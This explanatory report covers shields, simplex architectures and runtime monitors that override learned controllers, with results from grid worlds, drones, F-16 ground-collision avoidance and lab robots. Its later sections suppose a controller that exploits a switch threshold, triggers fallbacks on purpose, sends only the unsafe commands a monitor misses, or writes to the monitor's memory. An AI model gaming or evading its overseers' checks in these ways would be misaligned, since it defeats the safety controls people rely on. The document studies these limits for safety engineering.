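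The second proof guarantees less when the abstraction is less precise. If the tank's actual inflow never exceeded 1.5 litres per second, the agent could safely open the valve at 94 litres, since $94 + 3 \times 1.5 = 98.5$. Because its abstraction allows for 2 litres per second, the shield would still block this action and still count as minimally interfering.

Third, a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges with a shield in place, because the shield and the environment together behave like a larger MDP. This requires that the learner can observe the shield's state and that the way the shield replaces actions doesn't change over time.

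### What happened when agents trained with shields

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on five small tasks. In the two robot tasks, the agent had to visit coloured regions in a given order. In the car task, a deep neural network learned to drive a car clockwise around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. The car had eight sensors that detected walls less than 60 pixels away.

| Task | What the shield had to prevent | Time to compute the shield | Result |
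|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9×9 grid | Hitting walls | Under 2 seconds | Only the unshielded agents had episodes with negative reward, and the shielded agent tended to learn faster |
| Robot on a 15×9 grid | Hitting walls or a moving obstacle | Under 2 seconds | One of four shielded versions found the best path |
| Car | Hitting walls | 2 seconds | The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training |
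| Water tank | Overflow, running dry, switching too soon | Under 1 second | All agents found the best policy, the shielded ones much sooner |
| Pacman on an 18×5 grid | Collisions with the ghost | Under 7 seconds | The shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode |

The four shielded versions on the larger grid differed in whether the agent ranked three actions or proposed one, and in whether it received a penalty when the shield overrode it. In the successful version, the agent ranked three actions and received no penalty.

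These results are less surprising given that the shield is built from knowledge that the unshielded agent has to gain by crashing. On the robot grids, the abstraction was even an exact model of the environment. The experiments show that this knowledge helps in small environments where someone already has it.

In their 2025 survey, Koenighofer and colleagues repeated the comparison with a newer learning algorithm. One drone had to deliver packages on a grid while avoiding buildings and a second drone. They computed the shield assuming that the second drone was trying to cause a collision, so the guarantee held however that drone flew. The agent received a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for violations and a small penalty for every step. In results averaged over five runs, the unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward as the shielded one.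 The shielded agent reached that level in a fraction of the time and never had a collision.

An agent trained without a shield does not always learn to do as well as a shielded one. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) put an agent on a grid with a patrolling adversary. The agent quickly learned to reach the goal with a shield that allowed no risk, but without a shield it never learned to avoid the adversary, and the number of times it was caught kept rising throughout training.

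### Allowing a small risk

A shield that allows no risk treats unlikely events the same as likely ones. If a sensor fails once in a million readings and a failure could cause a crash, the environment player in the game can always choose the failure, and the agent may have no safe action left. Probabilistic shields keep the probabilities of the MDP and block an action only if its risk is too high.

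Shields that tolerate some risk usually look a limited number of steps ahead. With no time limit, even a tiny risk at every step adds up to a near certainty of a safety violation, and the shield would have to forbid almost as much as one that tolerates no risk. Koenighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon $h$ to the length of the mission, the battery life or the time a safety procedure needs.

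Let $x_h(s)$ be the smallest probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps from state $s$, if the agent acts as safely as possible. For unsafe states it is 1. For all others it is 0 when $h = 0$, and otherwise

$$x_h(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x_{h-1}(s').$$

The sum is the risk of action $a$, meaning the chance of disaster if the agent takes $a$ now and is as careful as possible afterwards. The shield allows $a$ if this risk is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$. The computation takes time proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

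When the delivery drone flies north next to a building, the wind has a 5% chance of pushing it into the wall. If the drone can otherwise continue without further danger, flying north has a risk of 0.05. A shield with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ allows it, and one with $\varepsilon = 0.03$ doesn't. If every action in a state exceeds the threshold, Pranger and Könighofer's shield allows only the actions with the lowest risk.

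Koenighofer and colleagues trained a drone on a windy grid of this kind, where the wind had a 5% chance of displacing it at each step. They used a horizon of 20 steps and thresholds $\varepsilon$ of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest route, through a narrow and risky passage close to a building. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$ or $0.05$, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them. With $\varepsilon = 0$, it flew all the way around and earned less reward in the end. The drones with nonzero thresholds learned faster and earned more than either the unshielded drone or the one with $\varepsilon = 0$.

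Pranger and Könighofer found a similar pattern on a slippery path beside lava, where the agent had a 10% chance of slipping on each tilted tile. Shielded agents with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 earned a high reward early in training and rarely fell in. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training.

### Why a limit on each step does not limit the total

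The threshold applies to each decision separately, so it doesn't account for risk that accumulates over several decisions. Koenighofer and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that makes four decisions in a row. Each time, it can choose action A, which is harmless, or action B, which has a 10% chance of ending in an unsafe state. The total risk over the four decisions must not exceed 10%.

At the first step, the shield allows B, because the agent could choose A from then on and stay within 10%. If nothing bad happens, the same reasoning applies at the second step, and again at the third and fourth. An agent that chooses B every time reaches an unsafe state with probability

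$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%.$$

The shield works as defined, but the system has more than three times the permitted risk. Koenighofer and colleagues acknowledge this and discuss two alternatives. A shield could remember past risks and allow B only once, but they find that such methods tend to be overcautious and hard to compute. A shield could also forbid B altogether, but in other environments the same rule would leave the agent with no permitted action even though safe policies exist.

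*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that, for any limit on risk strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield is both safe for every agent and fully permissive. A fully permissive shield never interferes with an agent that already meets the requirement. A shield can have both properties when no risk is tolerated.

The proof needs only a very small environment. A coin toss sends the agent to a left or a right room. Each room offers a careful action and a reckless one that is certain to end in disaster. The risk limit is 50%. An agent that is reckless in only one room, whether left or right, meets the limit, but an agent that is reckless in both is certain to end in disaster.

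Suppose the agent lands in the left room and proposes the reckless action. The shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the right room. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with an agent that may have been within the limit. If it allows the action, it has to block the reckless action in the right room, which interferes with an agent that is reckless only there.

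#### Keeping an account of risk

Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. Their optimistic shield gives the agent a risk budget and deducts from it whenever the agent does something riskier than necessary. Let $V_{\min}(s)$ be the smallest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from $s$, and $Q_{\min}(s,a)$ the same probability after action $a$. After the choices $a_0, \dots, a_t$, the account stands at

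$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(\text{path up to step } k)\,\bigl(Q_{\min}(s_k,a_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\bigr).$$

The shield allows an action as long as this sum stays within the limit minus the starting state's $V_{\min}$. In the four-step example, the first B brings the sum to 0.1, the maximum allowed. A second B would bring it to $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$, so the shield blocks it.

The optimistic shield never blocks an agent that meets the requirement, so by the theorem it can't always be safe. In the two-room example, a reckless action in either room adds $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ to the total, which is within the limit, so the shield allows an agent that is reckless in both. The pessimistic shield instead assumes that the agent would have done its worst on every path it did not take. It is always safe, but it blocks the reckless action in both rooms.

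Saturated shields, as Heck and colleagues call them, lie between the two. A saturated shield is safe, but allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. In the example, one such shield could allow the reckless action in the left room and never in the right. There are usually many saturated shields, and the order in which the engineers consider the actions determines which one they get.

To approach such a shield, the method starts with one that allows only the safest actions and goes through a log of what the agent has tried to do. For each logged action and the history that led to it, the method calculates the worst risk that any agent could then reach. It permits the action only if that risk is within the limit. The log can grow while the system runs, but the shield may change only between episodes. If it changed within an episode, an agent would get permission for whichever room it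 landed in, left or right, and its total risk would again be 100%.

The researchers tested these shields on three grid worlds and a power-management task, with agents that were greedy, timid or random. Each cell in the table lists the probability of reaching an unsafe state, then the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed. The step-by-step shield judges each action by how much it adds to the minimal risk.

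| Task, agent and risk limit | Unshielded risk | No risk allowed | Step-by-step | Built from a log | Built while running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, greedy, 1% | 47.9% | 0% / 77% | 47.9% / 100% | 1.0% / 79% | 1.0% / 79% |
| Drone delivery, greedy, 20% | 24.0% | 0% / 21% | 24.0% / 100% | 20.0% / 66% | 16.0% / 54% |
| Drone delivery, random, 20% | 96.2% | 0% / 72% | 5.2% / 84% | 0% / 72% | 0% / 72% |

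In the power-management task, the step-by-step shield let every action through and left the risk at almost 48 times the limit. The new shields kept the risk within the limit in all three cases. With the random drone, the step-by-step shield also kept the risk within the limit, although its design did not guarantee this, and it allowed more actions than the new shields.

The guarantee requires more data and memory. Heck and colleagues assume that the engineers know the whole MDP, including its probabilities. In most of the tests, the shields came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000 construction steps. They used up to about 430 megabytes of memory, compared with about 10 for the shield that allows no risk, and still answered at least 700 queries per second.

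### How large an environment can be

The time needed to compute a shield is proportional to the size of the game, and the number of states multiplies with each added variable, as it does in offline reachability analysis. On a grid of 100 cells, adding a second drone raises the number of states from 100 to 10,000, and adding a third raises it to a million.

The main remedy is to leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. A delivery drone's shield can ignore the temperature and the destination, even though the learning component may need both. Koenighofer and colleagues report that the best methods handle environments with billions of states, but expect real applications to need far more. Continuous speeds and positions add to the difficulty, because engineers have to divide them into ranges or use other mathematical methods. With several agents that act independently, most verification problems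 have no general algorithm.

#### When the agent cannot see the exact state

The shields described so far require the system's exact state, but a robot with poor sensors may be able to narrow its location only to several places. The shield then has to track the set of all states that fit the observations so far, which researchers call the belief support, and allow only actions that are safe from every state in the set. It needs a list of which transitions are possible, but not their exact probabilities.

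Tracking sets of possible states makes the problem much larger. A maze with 65 states has $2^{65}-1$ possible belief supports, or about 37 billion billion, although most of them never occur. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) splits the environment into parts, such as the four quarters of a maze, and computes a shield for each. Each part also includes the states just across its border, where its model stops. While the agent runs, every local shield checks the possible states in its part, and the agent may take only the actions that all of them allow.

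Splitting the shield made little difference in the smallest cases but a large difference in bigger ones. For a maze with 101 states, it cut the computing time from 598 seconds to 55. For a maze with 401 states, the single shield ran out of time, while the split version took 1,605 seconds. Carr and colleagues claim that their method can handle environments two orders of magnitude larger than before. In their table of computing times, the largest model of stated size that only the split version solved has 49,235 states, about five times as many as the largest the single shield solved.

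They prove by induction that no action allowed by all the local shields can lead to an unsafe state. The theorem does not show that such an action always exists, although Alshiekh and colleagues require this in their definition of correctness. The local shield for each part treats a state across the border as harmless unless that state is itself unsafe. As the construction is stated, a local shield could therefore let the agent cross into a neighbouring part at a state from which that part offers no safe way to continue.

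#### When nobody has a model

All these methods need a model before the agent starts. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the safe region from recorded transitions. This region is a set of states from which the agent can stay inside the set for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The calculation runs backwards step by step, like the one for probabilistic shields, but uses cautious estimates in place of the unknown probabilities. States with little data get low safety estimates, so they are left out of the region.

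The method still needs a good deal of prior knowledge. Engineers must supply an initial safe set and a list of features of states and actions, and the true transition probabilities must be a linear function of those features. The proof also requires a separate, independently collected dataset for each backward step. In practice, a designer would want to reuse the data and enlarge the region as the agent explores. Hashimoto and colleagues say that their certificate does not cover such repeated updates without a further argument, and they describe the resulting shield as a practical template.

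#### Tools

Pranger and Könighofer's TempestPy, a Python library, connects a shield to a learning algorithm. Until recently, users had to write much of the software for this themselves. The user supplies a model, a safety property and a threshold. The library calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and then places the shield between the agent and its environment as a pre-shield or a post-shield.

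The user still has to write the model in a specialised language, along with a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states. The software generates the model automatically for MiniGridSafe, a set of practice grids with slippery tiles and hostile characters. Pranger and Könighofer plan similar translations for robotics and multi-agent libraries. For now, their tool lists every state of the model, which restricts it to small environments.

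## Where have fallback controllers and shields been used, and with what results?

The United States Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to its F-16 fighters in 2013. Auto GCAS works much like a simplex architecture, except that it overrides a human pilot. It has one fallback manoeuvre, and a decision module that starts the manoeuvre at the last moment when it would still save the aircraft.

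### The F-16's last-moment pull-up

The system guards against controlled flight into terrain. Lyons, Ho and colleagues, who studied test pilots' trust in the system, define this as a crash in which a properly working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is unaware of the danger or unable to avoid it in time. A pilot may black out in a hard turn, for example, or lose track of which way is up. These crashes account for 75% of F-16 fatalities, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the Air Force Research Laboratory.

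While the pilot flies, the software keeps predicting the path the jet would take if the recovery began now. Skoog's 2009 NASA slides, *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, divide this path into a short delay, the manoeuvre and a climb away. The software also scans a stored terrain map and builds a profile from the highest point in each band of distance ahead. According to Thuloweit's *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the autopilot takes over when the predicted path touches this profile. It rolls the jet upright and pulls up at about 5 G until the jet is clear of the ground, then returns control to the pilot.

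The strength of the pull determines how long the system can wait. If an aircraft dives at angle $\delta$ and constant speed $v$, and the wings then carry $n$ times its weight, levelling out costs a height of

$$\Delta h = \frac{v^2}{g}\,\ln\frac{n-\cos\delta}{n-1}.$$

A jet diving at 45 degrees and 250 m/s loses about 450 metres of altitude in a 5-G pull-up and about 1,640 metres in a 2-G one. Each second of delay before the pull-up adds another 177 metres to the loss. A jet that can pull up hard can therefore fly much closer to the ground before the system has to act.

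In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness over the American Southwest in a turn of more than 8 G. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes how the jet fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds while the instructor called "recover" over the radio. The jet's automatic recovery system rolled it upright and pulled it out of the dive. The student regained consciousness and also began to pull up, but only after the system had started the recovery. The instructor later had to work out from the cockpit recording whether the student or the system had saved the aircraft.

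AFRL credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Its earlier count was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest save in July 2020. The pilot had passed out in that save and in one other that year. Popular Science reports that the system engaged at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one and about 4,000 in the other. In 2016 the Air Force expected the system to save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet, so the number of lives saved has already passed the forecast.

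These figures cover only successes, so they don't show how often the system has pulled up a jet that was in no danger, or how often a jet has hit the ground with the system switched on. AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes, but we can't confirm that estimate from these figures.

### Why preventing collisions comes third

The designers gave the system three requirements, in order of priority:

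1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the jet lose control, exceed the limits of pilot or aircraft, or put either in danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** It must stay in the background while the pilot flies low, fights or flies in close formation.
3. **Prevent collisions.**

Preventing ground collisions is the system's purpose but comes last in its priorities, because a failure to act leaves the pilot no worse off than in a jet without the system, whereas a violent pull-up at the wrong moment could cause an accident that would not otherwise have happened. Skoog's slides therefore allow a recovery only when it is reasonably certain not to make things worse. Fighter pilots also fly close to the ground on purpose. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

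The flight tests examined both kinds of error. To test the recoveries, pilots aimed the jet at a mountain and let the system pull it up. The test team measured each run by its available reaction time, which is how many seconds later the recovery could have started and still cleared the ground. Engineers simulated every run first. The initial runs left at least four seconds, and the team then reduced the margin to three, two and finally 1.5, stopping sooner if the crew became uncomfortable. In the 45-degree dive above, 1.5 seconds is about 265 metres of height. To look for needless activations, the crew of the final test flight flew low through the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada, according to Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*. Edwards AFB News' *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that engineers have since adjusted the predictions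 and altitude buffers to widen the protection and reduce nuisance activations.

Shapiro reports that by the end of testing in 2010, the system had made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure. These tests do not provide the kind of proof that simplex and shield designers aim for. Even if the recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, they could only rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 1 in 560. That rate would be far too high for a component that had to work on every flight, but it is good enough here because the system only has to work on the rare occasions when the pilot has already failed.

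#### A pilot who knows about the override

F-16 pilots know what the system does. Both men in the 2016 incident told Thuloweit that their squadron briefs pilots on it and that their checklist includes checking that it is on before takeoff. Pilots can also stop an automatic recovery at any time, according to the trade publication Airforce Technology.

The extent of the pilot's authority was disputed during development. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, pilots insisted on having the final say over their aircraft, and the test team at first let the pilot override the system in every case. Extensive testing and talks with pilots of the newer F-22 changed that attitude.

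Pilots and the designers of the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system both want to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground. When the system takes over, the pilot is usually unconscious, disoriented or looking elsewhere, so it has never had to work against a pilot who was trying to defeat it. This limits what its record can show about a learned controller, which may have learned to pursue something that the override prevents. The record does show how important it is to avoid needless interventions when whoever is being overridden can turn the system off.

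### A version for light aircraft, and a standard

Many civil pilots ignore or disable terrain warning systems that give too many false alarms. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) therefore argue in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a report sponsored by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that a version of Auto GCAS for light aircraft needs a lower nuisance rate than those systems have. They tested an experimental version on 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours, using NASA software connected to a commercial autopilot and automatic throttle.

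Certified autopilots generally command less than 2 G, so the recovery has to begin earlier than in a fighter. The tests still produced few nuisance activations, and LeClair and colleagues suggest that a gentle recovery can be enough if the software can choose among several escape paths. For example, an aircraft in a valley may be able to turn away from a slope it could not climb over. The system also avoided the terrain when the team re-created accidents from the files of American crash investigators. But the tests also exposed critical deficiencies in the NASA software, and 61 hours of testing is too short to measure how often rare failures occur.

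The proposed design limits the damage that a faulty override can do. The collision software sends its commands to the autopilot, which carries them out only at its normal rates. A fault can therefore send the aircraft in the wrong direction but cannot abruptly move its controls to their limits. The pilot must also be able to disconnect the system and take over at once. LeClair and colleagues class a needless pull-up as an unsafe condition, rather than a nuisance, if the pilot would have to intervene to prevent an accident. Their report proposes a route to certification, which the FAA has not adopted as policy.

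NASA designed the software with a runtime assurance standard in mind, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), or F3269-21, from the international standards organisation ASTM. This is the current edition, and it replaced *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), which covered only unmanned aircraft. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, whose group included engineers from the FAA, Boeing and the German Aerospace Center, explained the reasoning behind the revision.

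Aircraft makers normally show that software is safe by following strict design processes. The standard offers runtime assurance as an alternative for functions that are too complex for these processes or were not developed to traditional aerospace standards. A neural network would be an obvious candidate. But the standard describes an architecture, and an aircraft maker still has to supply evidence that its own monitor and fallback work.

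### Neural networks on a pendulum and a rover

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* reports two experiments in which researchers trained a small neural network controller in simulation, then ran it on a physical machine alongside a simple fallback controller.

The first machine was a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a horizontal arm that a motor swings. The network had 769 parameters and had to keep the pole upright. The fallback was a standard linear controller with an ellipsoidal recoverable region, $x^\top P x < 1$. After a switch, control returned to the network only once $x^\top P x$ had fallen below 0.1. When someone pushed the pole hard, the network began to lose control of it. The monitor switched to the fallback, which steadied the pole, and the network then resumed.

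The researchers estimated the ellipsoid numerically and tested it by sampling. They simulated states along its boundary, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the fallback controller recovered from all of them. They acknowledge that this is not an absolute guarantee. Their monitor checked only the pendulum's current state, without the prediction that the simplex proof requires. They omitted the prediction because the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true region and computing time was short. The slowest of 10,000 measured control cycles, including the network's calculation, took 3.976 of the 4 milliseconds available. The omission never caused a failure in their tests.

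The second machine was a wheeled rover that drove itself along a laboratory corridor about 20 metres long, with two bends. Its monitor used laser distance readings to define three zones around obstacles. It capped the speed at 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle zone. In the innermost zone, it stopped the rover until a human approved a restart. The researchers set these limits by experiment, because the wheels slipped on the smooth floor.

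In normal runs the network drove well and the monitor never had to stop it. The researchers then made things harder:

- They commanded close to the rover's top speed of 3 m/s straight at a wall, and the zones slowed it in time.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds.
- They simulated a cyberattack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover weaved from side to side, and the monitor reduced its speed several times, but it reached the end of the corridor without a safety stop.

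The side zones are a weak point. The researchers kept them small because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many false stops. They considered this safe because the network could not command more than 1 m/s. The safety of the side zones therefore depended on the untrusted network's speed limit, which the simulated attack removed. The rover got through, but one successful run is weak evidence that the side zones are large enough at 2 m/s.

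The researchers give no override rates for either machine, whereas Jäger and colleagues gave one for their delivery robot.

### Simulated cars that are safe but fail their mission

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) extended the decision module's test to cover mission failures, such as a car avoiding every collision but not reaching its destination. The car had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach a goal before its fuel budget ran out. Like a deadline, the fuel budget makes completing the task a safety property.

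At each step, the monitor predicts the effects of the proposed command over the next few steps. It rejects the command if the car would come too close to an obstacle or the road's edge, or could no longer complete the mission. When it rejects a command, a fallback controller keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

All the tests took place in a driving simulator. In the main experiment, the overridden component was a rule-based planner, not a learned one, and the researchers added faults to its commands, such as skipping a checkpoint. They tested each method on the same 108 runs.

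| Method | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No runtime assurance | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Simplex, checking driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Monitor of the current mission state | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Monitor that predicts mission and safety | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The ordinary simplex architecture detected no mission faults because it was not designed to. The monitor that checked only the current state did detect them, but often too late to save the mission, so it intervened constantly without benefit. Looking ahead helped only when the horizon was long enough. The system completed just over half of its missions with a horizon of one or two steps, and about 72% with four or more.

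Tsai and Hariri also ran a smaller test with a neural network that someone else had trained for motorway driving. In 36 runs, the network completed 28% of its missions alone, 25% with a simplex that checked only driving safety, and 75% with the new monitor.

Without injected faults, the monitor wrongly rejected 8% of acceptable commands at the four-step horizon that Tsai and Hariri recommend. They seem to have measured this on very few runs, since all the success rates they give for it are multiples of one sixth.

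Of the 30 runs that failed with the new monitor, 24 involved a failure of basic driving safety. The fallback controller had taken over in all 30 but could not rescue the mission. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the detection mostly works and that the fallback needs to be stronger. The two are hard to separate, though, because this monitor, unlike a simplex decision module, doesn't check whether the fallback could recover after a command is carried out. It can therefore accept a command that puts the car in a position the fallback can't recover from. Tsai and Hariri tested the monitor and fallback but did not prove that either is safe.

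### How far the record reaches

The evidence is strongest where the override is simple and the component it overrides is human. Auto GCAS, which overrides the pilot, has been in service for more than a decade. It uses a single manoeuvre and a map of ground that doesn't move. AETC's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows Air Force technicians still maintaining it in March 2026. The neural networks run on real hardware were small and controlled slow or stationary machines in laboratories and on test tracks. The F-16 collision tests of black-box simplex took place in simulation.

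Shields have an even shorter record. Koenighofer and colleagues note that researchers first applied them to computer games and only recently took what they call "first steps" in robotics and autonomous driving. Work on large models is at an even earlier stage. Zheng and colleagues propose a simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use foundation models, but they would not let those models control the machine directly, and they list certification among the unsolved problems.

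The learned controllers on the pendulum, on the rover and in Tsai and Hariri's simulator had all finished training before anyone added a monitor. The networks could not adapt to being overridden, so these tests provide no evidence about a controller that keeps learning while a switch or shield corrects it.

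## What is the learning component told about the switch or the shield?

A controller that trains under a switch or a shield can be "aware" of being overridden in three different senses.

- **The state of the override mechanism is part of its input.** Along with the speed and the distance to the wall, a network might receive a signal for which controller is in command.
- **Overrides affect what it learns.** Each override changes what happens next, and so changes the rewards. The designer may also attach a penalty. The network can learn from all this without ever receiving a signal that an override took place.
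- **It represents the mechanism and plans around it.** It can predict that a certain proposal would trigger an override, and it uses that prediction when it chooses.

A controller can have one kind of awareness without the others. A network may receive the mechanism's state and not use it. An agent may also become able to plan around an override without anyone building in that ability. Some agents learn a model of their environment and plan with it, and that model can include the shield's effects. If the valve of the water tank stays shut every time the agent proposes "open" above 93 litres, the agent can learn this the same way it learns how fast the tank fills.

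### Simplex: a proof over every command

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) points out that the traditional simplex architecture treats the learning component as a black box. The traditional architecture neither assumes nor rules out that the component is aware in any of the three senses.

This works because of what the proof quantifies over. Let $R$ be the recoverable region, $A$ the set of all commands that the learning component can send, and $E(x,a)$ the action that the system executes when the plant is in state $x$ and the component proposes $a$. At every check, the decision module has to make this statement true:

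$$\forall x \in R,\ \forall a \in A:\ \text{executing } E(x,a) \text{ keeps the plant safe and ends the period in } R.$$

The statement applies to commands regardless of which controller sends them or why. "For every $a$" covers the command of a well-trained network, the output of a random number generator, and the command an expert would pick after studying the decision module's source code for weaknesses.

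A component that plans ahead sends a sequence of commands and may choose each one based on everything that has happened so far. But every command is still a member of $A$, and the proof covers them one at a time. For a plan to take the plant out of $R$, one of its commands would have to be the first to do so, and no such command exists. The decision module checks each command after receiving it, so the component can't wait for the result and then substitute a different command.

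Unlike a proof that covers every command, good test results don't rule out unsafe commands that the monitor would miss. Suppose a monitor caught 99.9% of the unsafe commands in a large test. That figure is an average over the commands in the test, and a component that knew which ones got through could send only those.

The component can still benefit from knowing about the switch. If it knew the car's switching threshold, it could accelerate each time it regained command, producing the ride that ended 3 centimetres from the wall. It could also trigger the fallback on purpose at every opportunity, so that the car never arrived. The car doesn't hit the wall in either case, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the ride is comfortable or that the car completes its journey.

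The designers also have to cover all of $A$, and sometimes they don't. The side zones of the laboratory rover were adequate only while the network commanded no more than 1 m/s. A probabilistic shield's theorem may limit only the risk of each decision, not the total risk. That limit holds for every agent, but an agent that takes the permitted 10% risk four times in a row has a total risk of 34%. Finally, commands have to be the component's only way of influencing the outcome. The proof doesn't cover writing to the decision module's memory, because that is not in $A$.

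### What shielding assumes

The safety proof for shields has the same form. Alshiekh and colleagues define correctness over every sequence of events that the environment, the shield and the agent can produce together. In the longer 2017 version of their paper, they write that an agent with a fixed policy "does not even need to know that it is shielded."

Yet their framework assumes that the "learner accepts elements from S × Q as state input," where $S$ is the set of environment states and $Q$ is the set of the shield's own states. The agent is aware of the shield in the sense that it receives the shield's internal state with every observation. The safety proof does not use this assumption, but Alshiekh and colleagues need it to show that learning converges, meaning that the agent's estimates eventually settle on the best policy.

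#### Why convergence needs the shield's state

Convergence proofs generally assume an MDP, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state, the chosen action and chance. A shield with a memory can break this assumption. In the water tank, the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. Suppose the agent sees only the water level and whether the valve is open. If the tank holds 50 litres, the valve is open and the agent proposes "closed," the shield's response depends on how long the valve has been open, which the agent can't see.

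If the valve opened one second ago, the shield keeps it open, and the level may rise by 2 litres in the next second. If it opened three or more seconds ago, the valve closes, and the level may fall by 1 litre. The observation and the proposal are the same in both cases, so the agent's estimate of the value of proposing "closed" averages the two, weighted by how often each occurs. Those weights change whenever the agent's policy changes, so the estimate has no fixed value to settle on.

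The ambiguity disappears if the agent also receives the shield's state, which includes how long the valve has had its setting. The shield and the environment then form a larger MDP whose states are pairs $(s,q)$. Let $\kappa(b \mid s,q,a)$ be the probability that the shield executes $b$ when the agent proposes $a$, and let $\delta(q,s,b)$ be the shield's next state. The larger MDP has the transition probabilities

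$$P'(s',q' \mid s,q,a) = \sum_{b\,:\,\delta(q,s,b)=q'} \kappa(b \mid s,q,a)\, P(s' \mid s,b).$$

The right-hand side depends only on the current pair and the proposal, as an MDP requires. An algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs therefore converges on this one too. The policy it converges to is the best one for the environment with the shield, which may differ from the best policy without it. The argument doesn't show convergence for algorithms that have no convergence proof on ordinary MDPs, including much of deep reinforcement learning.

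#### Why the corrections must not change

The formula also shows why the shield's rule for correcting actions has to stay fixed. If $\kappa$ changed during training, the same pair and the same proposal would have different consequences at different times, and nothing in the agent's input would explain the difference. The shield may choose its replacements at random, as long as the probabilities don't change.

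Designers have reasons to break this condition. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) infers the model behind the shield while the system runs, so the corrections can change as the model does. Koenighofer and colleagues suggest that a probabilistic shield could tighten its risk threshold when the agent starts to approach unsafe regions, and relax it as the agent becomes more proficient. They also state that convergence requires fixed corrections. A changing shield can meet this requirement if it eventually stops changing while the agent is still exploring, because the convergence argument can start from that point.

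#### When the agent can do without the shield's state

Some shields need only the current state to decide whether to override a move. In the 2017 version, Alshiekh and colleagues forbid the robot on the smaller grid to hit walls or to stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. Whether a move hits a wall depends only on the robot's cell, so an agent with a shield for this rule can learn from the ordinary state. Nothing in the agent's input shows that a move was overridden, and it learns in an environment where driving at a wall never causes a crash. The bomb rule is different because the cell doesn't show how long the robot has been there.

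#### Safety needs neither condition

An agent that never converges still stays in the winning region, because the shield executes only actions that keep it there. A shield that allows no risk could even choose a different replacement action every second, as long as each one was safe. Heck and colleagues, however, let a shield change only between episodes, for safety reasons.

### What the agent learns from an override

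When the shield replaces the agent's proposed action, the designer has to decide what to record in the agent's training data. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four options. The designer can record the proposed action with the reward that the executed action earned, or do the same with a penalty added. The designer can also record the executed action with its reward, or make two entries, one for the proposed action with a penalty and one for the executed action with its reward.

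The choice depends partly on the learning algorithm. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend tying the reward to the executed action, because that action earned it. Krasowski and colleagues add that this suits off-policy algorithms better than on-policy ones, because off-policy algorithms can learn from actions their current policy did not choose, while on-policy algorithms are designed for data from their own policy.

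The table lists the main interfaces between a shield and an agent.

| Interface | What the agent receives before it chooses | What it learns from an unsafe proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Post-shield without a penalty | The state | The proposal earned the reward of the action that replaced it |
| Post-shield with a penalty | The state | The proposal earned a negative reward |
| Post-shield with ranked actions | The state | As above, but for several actions at once |
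| Pre-shield with an action mask | The state and the list of safe actions | Nothing, because it can't choose an unsafe action |

Under Alshiekh and colleagues' assumption, "the state" in the table includes the shield's state. Ranking speeds up learning because an agent that lists three unsafe actions can make four updates in one step, one for each rejected action and one for the action that the shield executed. In their design, the agent always receives the executed action along with the reward, so it could detect every override, even an unlabeled one, by comparing that action with its own proposal.

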